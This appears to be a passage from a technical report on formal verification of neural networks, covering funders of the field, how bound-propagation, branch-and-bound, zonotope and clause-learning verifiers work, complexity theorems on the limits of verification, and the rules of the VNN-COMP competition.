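| DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency | Assured Autonomy programme | Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme |
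| German Research Foundation | None | One project |
| Private sources | Lu Jin Family Foundation | MathWorks and Safe Intelligence |

The Air Force entries are weak evidence of steady support. All six reference numbers are the same in both years, and the years in those numbers range from 2015 to 2022. Researchers often reuse acknowledgements, so the 2026 list doesn't prove that the Air Force was still funding this work.

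DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme sought continuing evidence, during design and in use, that vehicles and other machines with learned components would operate safely. This aim suits control researchers especially well because it concerns the whole machine. DARPA's other programme, ANSR, seeks to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, partly so that people can check and trust the results. A verifier may contribute to either programme, but neither had neural-network verification as its only goal. The competition reports list contract numbers for both programmes but no amounts.

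Other defence and aerospace organisations were interested in the research, though they may not have funded it. Michael Warren of HRL Laboratories, which Boeing and General Motors own, advertised jobs in formal methods for AI on *vnn-list* in November 2019. In February 2021 Ramesh Bharadwaj of the US Naval Research Laboratory used the list to invite papers for a workshop on trusted automated decision making.

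The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave a *CAREER* award to Huan Zhang, the faculty adviser to the α,β-CROWN team, with an estimated value of $597,023 over five years from August 2026. Zhang plans to use bound propagation, developed for neural networks, to build faster SMT solvers for problems with curved functions. The project would bring methods from neural-network verification back to SMT researchers, who helped start the field.

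In 2023 NSF also opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF asked for rigorous evidence about the safety of whole systems. Researchers could propose formal verification or other ways to provide that evidence, so the $20 million is not a measure of spending on verification.

The European Research Council supported Marta Kwiatkowska, who co-developed the early DLV tool, through an Advanced Grant for a project called fun2model. The council normally limited these grants to €2.5 million over five years. In June 2019 she advertised postdoctoral positions on the project at Oxford. Its subject was probabilistic reasoning about deep learning, which is broader than the proofs discussed here.

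The competition costs little by comparison. The organisers rent computers from Amazon, and in 2022 most of the machines on offer cost about $3 an hour. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours, so at that price, running every 2026 tool once on each main-track benchmark it entered would cost at most about $4,100. Test runs add to this, and in 2022 a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for them. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless describe the cost as high, and published the evaluation software so that teams could test their tools on their own servers.

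MathWorks and Safe Intelligence paid for computing in 2026, and both have a commercial interest in the field. MathWorks sells MATLAB, the engineering software required to run CORA and NNV. Safe Intelligence grew out of Alessio Lomuscio's research group at Imperial College London, whose verifier VeriNet came third in the 2022 competition. Another company, LatticeFlow, came from ETH Zurich, where its co-founder Martin Vechev leads the group behind AI2 and ERAN. Such companies are evidence that investors and customers will pay for help with testing and assessing AI systems, but weaker evidence of demand for formal proofs, because a company can also sell ordinary testing and monitoring.

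### Funders and the choice of problems

Reluplex is the clearest example of a link between a funder and a research problem. The Federal Aviation Administration helped pay for the research, and the main test case was a collision-avoidance system the agency was developing. The funding may have led the researchers to study aircraft, but Kochenderfer, one of the researchers, had worked on collision avoidance for years, so the grant may equally have followed an existing interest.

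The link is weaker in the 2022 competition, where military and aerospace interests are visible in the benchmarks but do not dominate them. The organisers acknowledged military funding, yet seven of the 12 scored benchmarks concerned images. Three concerned physical machines. One of these predicted the remaining life of aircraft equipment, and the other two included a system for avoiding collisions with the ground and a task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation. The last two benchmarks concerned databases and a special type of network.

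The large share of image problems probably has more to do with convenience. Public labelled image datasets already existed, and a researcher could turn any correctly classified image into a robustness specification without consulting an engineer. The competition's rules strengthened this tendency by letting competing teams propose benchmarks, since they had reason to choose problems their tools could at least partly solve.

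Neither acknowledgement list includes a company that develops large language models, although DeepMind researchers wrote influential early papers on training networks to be verifiable. The verifiers of the time could not handle models that large, which would have given these companies little reason to fund the work. Their absence from the lists therefore does not show that the field neglected language models for lack of their funding. The lists also omit the separate funding of most tool developers, including the French state's support for PyRAT. Comparing researchers' grant applications with the problems they went on to study would better test whether funders influenced their choices.

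## How the leading verifiers work

The interval method failed to prove y ≤ 3 in the two-input example because it did not account for the inputs that h1 and h2 share. The strongest current verifiers account for them by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines, and they split the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition and is named after two of the steps explained in this section.

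### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose a verifier has established that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. Only a ReLU with l < 0 < u, which could be either active or inactive, needs an approximation, and researchers call such a ReLU unstable. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, enclosed its output between two lines:

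ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, like the top of Ehlers's triangle. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the graph. Ehlers's triangle uses two lower lines, with slopes α = 0 and α = 1, which is more precise but requires a linear solver. With only one lower line, a verifier can compute bounds using just multiplication and addition. Replacing an activation function with straight-line bounds is called linear relaxation.

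CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, also handles smooth S-shaped functions. Where such a curve bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and a straight line between its ends lies below it. Where it bends upwards, the tangent lies below and the straight line above. If the range includes both kinds of bend, the program searches for tangents that pass through the ends of the curve. Handling these functions took only about 20% more computing time than handling ReLUs.

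### Substituting back to the input

Both ReLUs in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper lines are:

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3, which proves the specification. CROWN substitutes numbers only after the formula is written entirely in terms of the inputs.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To find an upper limit, it replaces each positively weighted neuron with its upper line and each negatively weighted neuron with its lower line. The result is a formula in the values entering that layer, which are weighted sums of the layer before. CROWN repeats the substitution until it reaches the inputs, then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula largest.

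The lines depend on the values of l and u for every hidden neuron. CROWN finds these by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output, beginning with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows in proportion to m²n³, whereas the work for exact solvers grows exponentially in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues could calculate a guaranteed robustness radius for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

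### Choosing α

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but some give much tighter bounds than others. Zhang and colleagues chose the α that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. That area is

α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2

so α = 1 is best when u is larger than |l|, and α = 0 when it is smaller. On large ReLU networks, this rule gave guaranteed radii 19% to 26% larger than an earlier method whose upper and lower lines had the same slope.

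The smallest area does not always give the tightest bound on the output. In the example, u equals |l|, so every α leaves the same area, and the rule sets α to 1 by convention. The lower lines then give y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2, whereas α = 0 gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjusted the αs automatically with a method called α-CROWN. It calculates how a small change in each α would affect the final bound, moves each α in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. In the example, the lower limit on y is −2 times the larger of the two αs, so reducing both from 1 to 0 raises the limit from −2 to 0. The program can stop at any point and the bound will still be sound.

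In deep networks, a better α in an early layer also narrows l and u in later layers, which tightens the lines there. A linear solver has to keep l and u fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. α-CROWN can therefore produce tighter bounds than a linear solver that uses the full triangle with the original l and u. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could also be ten to a hundred times faster.

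### Splitting into cases

The true maximum of y is 2, but the lines only give the bound y ≤ 3. To prove y ≤ 2, a verifier can split on the sign of x1 + x2. If the sum is negative, h1 is 0 and the upper line for h2 gives a bound of 2. If it is non-negative, h1 equals x1 + x2 and the bound is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits this case on the sign of x1 − x2.

| Case | h1 | h2 | Bound on y |
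|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 < 0 | 0 | at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 2 |

The three cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2. This method, called branch and bound, needed three cases, while checking every combination would have taken four. It can avoid far more cases in a large network, but at worst the number of cases still doubles with each unstable ReLU.

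Which ReLU a verifier splits first strongly affects the running time. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the ReLU with the highest estimate. Another, Filtered Smart Branching, calculates actual bounds for the few most promising candidates before choosing. A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU. This works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but poorly for images, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

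A split usually tightens the bound, but not always, because the search for α may settle on a worse value afterwards. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN on five networks. On four of them, more than 97% of the sequences of splits never worsened the bound, and on the fifth, 72% never did. The paper's tool uses this pattern to make several splits at once and check only some of the intermediate cases, which reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

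### How β carries the splits

A split makes one ReLU exact and also rules out some inputs, but plain CROWN still computes its bounds over the whole input region. Suppose the goal is a lower bound on y in the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0. With α = 0 for the second ReLU, the formula is y ≥ x1 + x2. CROWN minimizes x1 + x2 over the whole region and gets −2, at a point that the case excludes, instead of the correct bound of 0.

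Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of moving a constraint into the formula to be minimised. Each split ReLU gets a multiplier β, which must be at least 0. In this case the verifier subtracts β times the non-negative sum:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − β(x1 + x2)

The subtraction can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays valid for any permitted β. With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 0, the exact answer. If the split had made the ReLU's input negative, the verifier would add β times that input instead. In a deep network, each β term enters the formula at its ReLU's layer, and CROWN substitutes it back to the inputs along with the other terms. The verifier adjusts the αs and βs together.

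The multipliers can also help the verifier rule out impossible cases. For example, if two ReLUs have inputs x1 and x1 − 0.5, no value of x1 makes the first inactive and the second active. Giving both multipliers the same value β in this case adds βx1 − β(x1 − 0.5) = 0.5β to the lower bound. The bound rises without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case.

Xu and colleagues proved that without such a check, branch and bound can fail to reach an answer even after splitting every ReLU. Their program called a linear solver when too many cases remained undecided. Wang and colleagues' verifier avoided most of that computation. It was up to roughly a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear solvers on a standard benchmark of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

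### Cutting planes

Separate lines around each ReLU can still allow combinations that never occur. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the upper lines let h1 and h2 both equal 1.5, although both really equal 1. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of these false combinations. One for the example is:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

The constraint y ≤ x1 + 1 is valid because y is always the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of these exceeds x1 + 1 in the input region. It proves y ≤ 2 without splitting. Linear bounds on a single ReLU cannot express this constraint because it links two ReLUs.

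Finding useful cuts in a large network takes time. α,β-CROWN has two methods for finding them. GCP-CROWN uses cuts from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already proven. The benefit varies widely between problems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared BICCOS with β-CROWN on the same hardware. On the oval22 benchmark, where at most 29 specifications could be true, β-CROWN proved 20 and BICCOS proved 25. On cifar100, a benchmark of larger networks where at most 168 could be true, β-CROWN proved 119 and BICCOS only 121.

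### Clip-and-Verify

Each split gives the verifier information that could tighten l and u throughout the network. Verifiers usually calculated these limits once at the start and kept them, because repeating the full calculation for every case was too slow. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the full calculation takes 10 seconds per case. Clip-and-Verify, which they added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, reuses formulas the verifier has already calculated. Its faster version takes 0.3 seconds in the same example.

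Relaxed clipping, which takes less computation, shrinks the input region. If the goal in the two-input example is y ≤ 2.5, the earlier formula y ≤ x1 + 2 proves it wherever x1 is at most 0.5. Clipping removes that three quarters of the region, leaving only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1. Both ReLUs now have l = −0.5 and u = 2. Their new upper lines add up to y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the proof is complete without splitting a ReLU.

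Relaxed clipping always keeps a box, meaning a separate range for each input. If the useful constraint is slanted, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the smallest box around the remaining inputs may include many that the constraint excludes. Complete clipping keeps the slanted constraint and uses it to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. It adjusts one multiplier at a time and calculates the best value for each directly. In one comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds.

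Zhou and colleagues measured both versions on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the inputs. The benchmarks cover controller stability (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and computer systems such as databases (nn4sys).

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time without clipping | Time with relaxed clipping | Time with complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
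| lsnc | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases on lsnc by 96% but the running time by only 27%, and it made the verifier slower on nn4sys. With clipping, the verifier completed only one more proof across the three benchmarks. Clipping helped more on two harder problems about the stability of a quadrotor. α,β-CROWN could not solve them in three days without clipping, but it solved them in about 22 and 29 hours with complete clipping.

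The developers also reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that clipping could reduce total running time by more than half on stability problems. This matches the quadrotor results but not the lsnc results. For image classifiers, where the verifier splits ReLUs, clipping raised the number of cifar100 proofs from 119 to 126, and clipping combined with BICCOS raised it to 131.

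### Why graphics processors mattered

A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at once. CROWN suits this hardware because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, the same operations used to train and run neural networks. Linear solvers are a poor fit because each of their many steps depends on the one before. A GPU can also calculate bounds for hundreds of cases together, up to the limit of its memory.

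Xu and colleagues compared their GPU verifier with an earlier one that used linear solvers. On the hardest CIFAR-10 problems for one network, the earlier verifier checked an average of 1,843 cases per problem and took 2,875 seconds. The GPU verifier checked an average of 96,755 cases in 634 seconds, or about 240 times as many cases per second. On a deeper network, the earlier verifier ran out of time on 54% of problems, compared with 1.6% for the GPU verifier.

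The method of calculating bounds may have mattered less than the move away from linear solvers. Another GPU verifier, which used a different optimisation method, averaged 628 seconds on the same hard problems. But it was almost three times slower than Xu and colleagues' verifier on the deeper network.

These gains made it practical to verify networks far larger than the 300-ReLU ones Reluplex handled. Zhou and colleagues reported proofs for 144 images on a classifier with 3.6 million parameters, averaging about 10 seconds each. GPUs let a verifier settle far more cases before its time runs out, although the worst-case running time is still exponential. Ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition ran on machines with a GPU. Greater speed can mean less certainty about rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim soundness under rounded arithmetic only when the tool runs on a CPU.

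### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers carry a set of possible values forwards through the network instead of substituting formulas backwards. CORA and PyRAT represent this set as a zonotope, which is a central point plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. Because the values of different neurons can depend on the same variable, a zonotope preserves some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose.

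A zonotope usually encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and introduces one new variable, e, for the gap between them. In the two-input example this gives:

h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e1
h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e2
y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

The range for y is [−1, 3]. Its upper bound is tighter than the interval method's 4, but its lower bound is looser than the interval method's 0, so a verifier can get a tighter range by calculating both. Zonotope calculations are fast and run well on GPUs. Zonotopes are also convenient for specifications that compare several networks, because the zonotopes for all the networks can share the same variables. PyRAT's developers used them this way for the 2026 competition's new specification format.

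Star sets, used by nnenum and NNV, add linear constraints on the shared variables, so they can represent a split such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 exactly. Splitting both ReLUs in the example produces four star sets, which together give the exact output range, [0, 2]. The number of sets can double with each unstable ReLU, and finding a set's bounds usually requires a linear solver.

In return, the exact method can show every input that violates a specification, which could help an engineer more than a single counterexample. NNV starts with rough star sets and uses the exact method only if they fail. NNV also has a faster method for large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic, according to Ladner and colleagues.

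### Mixed-integer solving and clause learning

Mixed-integer solvers, which represent each ReLU exactly with an on-off variable, remain useful for small networks. α,β-CROWN runs such a solver on some small networks after calculating tight bounds l and u with α-CROWN. On large networks, the gain in precision doesn't justify the time needed to solve so many linear problems.

NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. It assumes that certain ReLUs are active or inactive, then uses bounds and a linear solver to check whether a counterexample could exist under those assumptions. If none can, it identifies the assumptions responsible and records a clause, a rule that stops it from trying that combination again.

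Suppose NeuralSAT rules out the case where ReLU 1 is active, ReLU 2 is inactive and ReLU 3 is active, and finds that the status of ReLU 1 doesn't matter. It can then learn the clause "ReLU 2 is active or ReLU 3 is inactive", which also rules out part of the search where ReLU 1 is inactive. Ordinary branch and bound would have to examine that part separately. BICCOS applies much the same idea with inequalities. If a2 and a3 are 1 when ReLUs 2 and 3 are active and 0 when they are inactive, the clause becomes a3 ≤ a2. Clause learning helps most when a few ReLUs are enough to rule out each case, and less when the proof depends on almost all of them.

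Vibecheck, a 2026 entrant, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also combines case splitting with bound propagation and linear solving. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) added inequalities that link several ReLUs, like the cut in the example. Calculating these for the whole network would take too long, so they selected a small group of ReLUs by adapting the rules for choosing which ReLU to split. The new version solved 49% more problems than the basic version of Marabou and took 17% less time. They tested it only on networks for handwritten digits and only against other methods inside Marabou, not against α,β-CROWN.

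## What theorems say about the limits of verification

Every complete verifier described so far may have to check a number of cases that doubles with each unstable ReLU. In 2017 Katz and colleagues gave a strong reason to think that no future verifier will avoid this growth on every network. Later theorems established limits for smooth activation functions, transformers, linear relaxations and intervals. Most of these theorems concern the worst possible network, so applying them to ordinary networks requires care.

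### A logic puzzle inside a network

The 2017 proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give this example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The problem is to find values that make the whole formula true. Here, setting B and D to true and the others to false works. Anyone can check such an answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every large formula. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

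Katz and colleagues turned each formula into a network. The inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a few neurons carry out each logical operation:

not: 1 − x
or: 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)
and: the sum of all the clauses

The "or" neurons output 1 if at least one of their three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the formula above, the network's output is 3 if all three clauses are true and less than 3 otherwise. A verifier that checks whether the output always stays below 3 must either find an assignment that makes the formula true or prove that none exists. The network is about as large as the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

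The theorem holds, but its original proof did not correctly handle inputs that are fractions. Katz and colleagues gave each input an extra circuit to exclude values that were not close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the circuit excludes nothing between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the inputs to each "or" add up to 1.5, every clause outputs 1, and every formula appears to be satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange instead required |x − 0.5| − 0.5 to equal 0, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. Two ReLUs can compute this expression. Katz and colleagues had repaired the same mistake differently in a longer version of their paper.

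A counterexample can always be checked quickly, but computer scientists expect that some true specifications have no short proof of any kind. This would limit the Reluplex paper's plan for producing proofs that an independent program could check, because some of those proofs would be enormous.

### Simple networks are no safer in the worst case

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their proof turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs. The first 2n add up to n/2 if every variable is 0 or 1, and to less if any variable lies in between. Each of the other m subtracts a positive amount if its clause is false. The output therefore reaches n/2 only when the formula is true. The problem also remains NP-hard if every weight must be 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

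*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks that calculate with a fixed number of bits and specifications about those bits. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder. Kuper and colleagues had hoped that low-precision arithmetic would make networks easier to verify. The result does not refute them, because it concerns the worst case and they were predicting typical running times.

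Limiting the number of unstable ReLUs makes verification easier. Fixing each unstable ReLU as active or inactive leaves a linear problem that is quick to solve, so even a huge network with only 20 unstable ReLUs requires solving at most about a million such problems.

### Smooth activation functions

A ReLU network divides into a finite number of linear cases, so a verifier can always finish by checking them all, however slowly. Smooth activation functions do not divide this way, so Isac and colleagues studied whether verifying networks that use them is decidable, meaning that some algorithm is certain to finish with the right answer.

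Two common smooth activation functions, tanh and the sigmoid e^x/(e^x + 1), are built from the exponential function. A specification for a network that uses them is therefore a statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and e^x. In the 1950s the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm could decide every statement of this kind, and the question was still open when Isac and colleagues wrote. If such an algorithm exists, verification of these networks is decidable.

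Isac and colleagues also proved a converse. They used three activation functions to construct the logarithm of any x between 0 and 1:

ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which lets a network specification express the statements needed to settle Tarski's problem. The proof depends on NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), which few people use. For networks with only sigmoids and tanh, a complete verifier might exist even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that one exists for sigmoid-type networks with a single hidden layer.

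The open problem matters little in practice, because the difficulty arises only when the network's maximum output exactly equals the limit. In that case, a verifier that keeps splitting the input region might never finish. Otherwise, it will eventually prove that the output stays below the limit, or a fine enough search will eventually find a counterexample. With a small error tolerance, verification becomes NP-complete, as it is for ReLUs. The soundness of tools such as CROWN does not depend on how the open problem is resolved.

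Another theorem in the same paper shows that any combination of linear conditions on the outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not", can be replaced by a condition on one number, using only a few extra neurons per condition. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is at least 0 exactly when neither a nor b is negative. A verifier that can bound a single output can therefore handle all such specifications.

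### Transformers and inputs of unlimited length

Some verification problems are undecidable, usually because something in them can grow without limit. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input sequence, such as a sentence, can make a given transformer encoder produce a given result. It proves that no algorithm can always decide this if the encoder uses exact numbers and the sequence may have any length. With the fixed-width arithmetic that real computers use, the problem becomes decidable, but some versions provably take exponential time in the worst case.

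A deployed language model has a maximum input length and limited precision, so it has a finite number of possible inputs and the undecidability theorem does not apply to it. The obstacle to verifying it is the number of inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^470 sequences of length 100. The theorem also does not apply to the small vision transformers in the verification competition, because they take images of one fixed size.

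Closed-loop verification has a similar limit, because a system may run for an unlimited time. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is undecidable for ReLU networks that repeatedly act on their surroundings, when the specification uses a rich language for describing how events may unfold. Researchers can still prove safety over a fixed number of steps, or find a proof that works for one particular system.

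### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast incomplete verifiers also have a limit. In the two-input example, where y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), CROWN's upper lines gave y ≤ 3, although the true maximum is 2. Ehlers's full triangles give the same bound. The triangle is the smallest convex shape around a ReLU's graph, so drawing better lines around each graph separately cannot improve the bound.

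Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a broad family of methods, including CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method. They called the limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to α-CROWN, because the proof already assumes the tightest bounds on each neuron that triangles can provide.

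To measure the barrier's effect, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle problem exactly, with separate linear problems for the limits on each neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processors and took more than 22 years of processor time. The table covers three networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It gives lower and upper limits on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have a counterexample. The exact solver is the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, with a time limit of one hour.

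| Training | Radius | Lower limit from attack | Range from exact solver | Upper limit from triangles | Upper limit from Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% exactly | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver gave an upper bound of 34.4% on the robust error, while triangles gave 61.6%. At least 27% of the test images were therefore robust but could not be proved robust with triangles. For the network trained for provable robustness, the two bounds differed by less than 3 percentage points, as expected, because Wong and Kolter's training favours networks for which triangle bounds are accurate.

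Salman and colleagues also compared the radius they could prove with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. On the digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the proven radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. Part of that gap may come from counterexamples the attack missed.

### Getting past the barrier

Splitting a ReLU into its two cases gets past the barrier because each case is exactly linear. A constraint that links several ReLUs can also do so, as the cutting plane in the earlier example did. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) showed that there is a third way, which still treats each ReLU separately but looks at its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the two-input example, x1 is at most 1, so:

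ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2
ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splitting.

Methods that consider many ReLUs together have a barrier too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied an ideal method that encloses each whole layer in the smallest possible convex shape. In their example, x1 and x2 again range over [−1, 1], and the network computes:

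u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
y = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

When u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is at most 1, and the lowest possible y is 1. But the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both reachable, so any convex shape that contains them also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where y would be 0. The ideal method therefore cannot prove even y ≥ 0.5.

Mao and colleagues proved that this error can be arbitrarily large. The problem remains even if a verifier considers any fixed number of layers together, or if the network uses sigmoids or tanh instead of ReLUs. Splitting the input region removes the error. In the example, if a verifier splits on the signs of the two sums inside the ReLUs, no case includes the false point (1, 1), and the lower limit on y is exactly 1. Adding carefully designed neurons that leave the network's function unchanged can also make the ideal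 method exact, but triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already split, and these theorems show why better relaxations reduce the number of cases but cannot always replace splitting.

### What intervals can and cannot certify

Intervals are less precise than triangles, and their limits appear even in very small problems. One example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one labeled differently from the others. A network with one hidden layer can classify everything correctly up to the natural boundaries at −1 and 1. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that whatever ReLU network is used, intervals cannot verify every true robustness claim that stops short of those boundaries.

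The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose neighbouring points are 2 apart, their labels alternate, and each must be provably robust within a radius α of at most 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that no such network can achieve this for 2/α + 5 or more points, rounding 2/α up. For a radius of 0.5, nine points are too many, even though the regions around neighbouring points are 1 unit apart.

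The same three researchers had earlier proved a positive theorem, called universal certified approximation. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error tolerance above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that even its interval bounds are accurate to within the tolerance. The two theorems are compatible because intervals can certify the three points up to a radius of 0.99 on one network and 0.999 on another, but no single network works for every radius below 1. The positive theorem does not show that such a network would be small or that training would find it.

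Mirman and colleagues argue that their negative result helps explain why the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then about 60%, when ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The theorem is weak evidence for this because it concerns proofs that must hold right up to the boundary between classes, while a benchmark uses one small, fixed radius. Networks that are too small, or that are hard to train, could produce the same gap.

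### Does "hard in the worst case" mean hopeless?

Chip designers routinely use solvers for logical formulas, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete, because formulas from real circuits are usually far easier to solve than the worst cases. Katz and colleagues expected the same of neural networks, and their ACAS Xu proofs needed only a tiny fraction of the possible case splits.

The experiments by Salman and colleagues are a better test because they compare networks of the same size, with just 200 ReLUs each. On the networks trained for provable robustness, the exact solver settled every image within its time limit. On an ordinarily trained network at a radius of 0.05, it could only place the robust error between 53.4% and 94.0%, leaving about 41% of the images undecided. The NP-completeness theorem applies equally to both kinds of network, so it cannot explain why training for provable robustness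 made verification easier.

The number of unstable ReLUs probably explains much of it. A smaller radius leaves fewer of them, which fits the steep rise in Reluplex's running time as the radius grew. Salman and colleagues also cite work by Xiao and others, who trained networks specifically to speed up exact verification, which reduced the networks' performance somewhat. Wong and Kolter's training also reduced accuracy on unaltered digits. Their network for a radius of 0.1 misclassified 4.1% of these digits, and the one for 0.3 misclassified 39.2%, compared with 2.1% for the ordinary network.

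The pessimists are therefore wrong about networks in general but partly right about networks trained without verification in mind. An exact solver failed on many images when applied to an ordinary digit classifier with only 200 ReLUs, so hard problems also arise outside artificial cases such as SAT ReLU, a competition test set built from logical formulas by much the same construction as the 2017 proof. Researchers cannot use these theorems to predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network, so they have to run the verifier to find out.

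## What the competitions measured

The annual competition is the field's main test of how verifiers perform on trained networks. The VNN-COMP website lists eight years up to 2026 instead of seven, apparently because it includes a 2019 workshop that preceded the first competition. All the problems are open-loop, and Sasaki describes the separate closed-loop competition as complementary.

### The rules

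A benchmark is a set of related instances. The person who proposes it sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits should add up to no more than six hours. In the regular track of 2026, the limits ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16, the large image classifier.

The organisers run every tool on rented computers. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but only 8 or 32 processors. The competition therefore compares tools at a similar rental price rather than algorithms on the same hardware.

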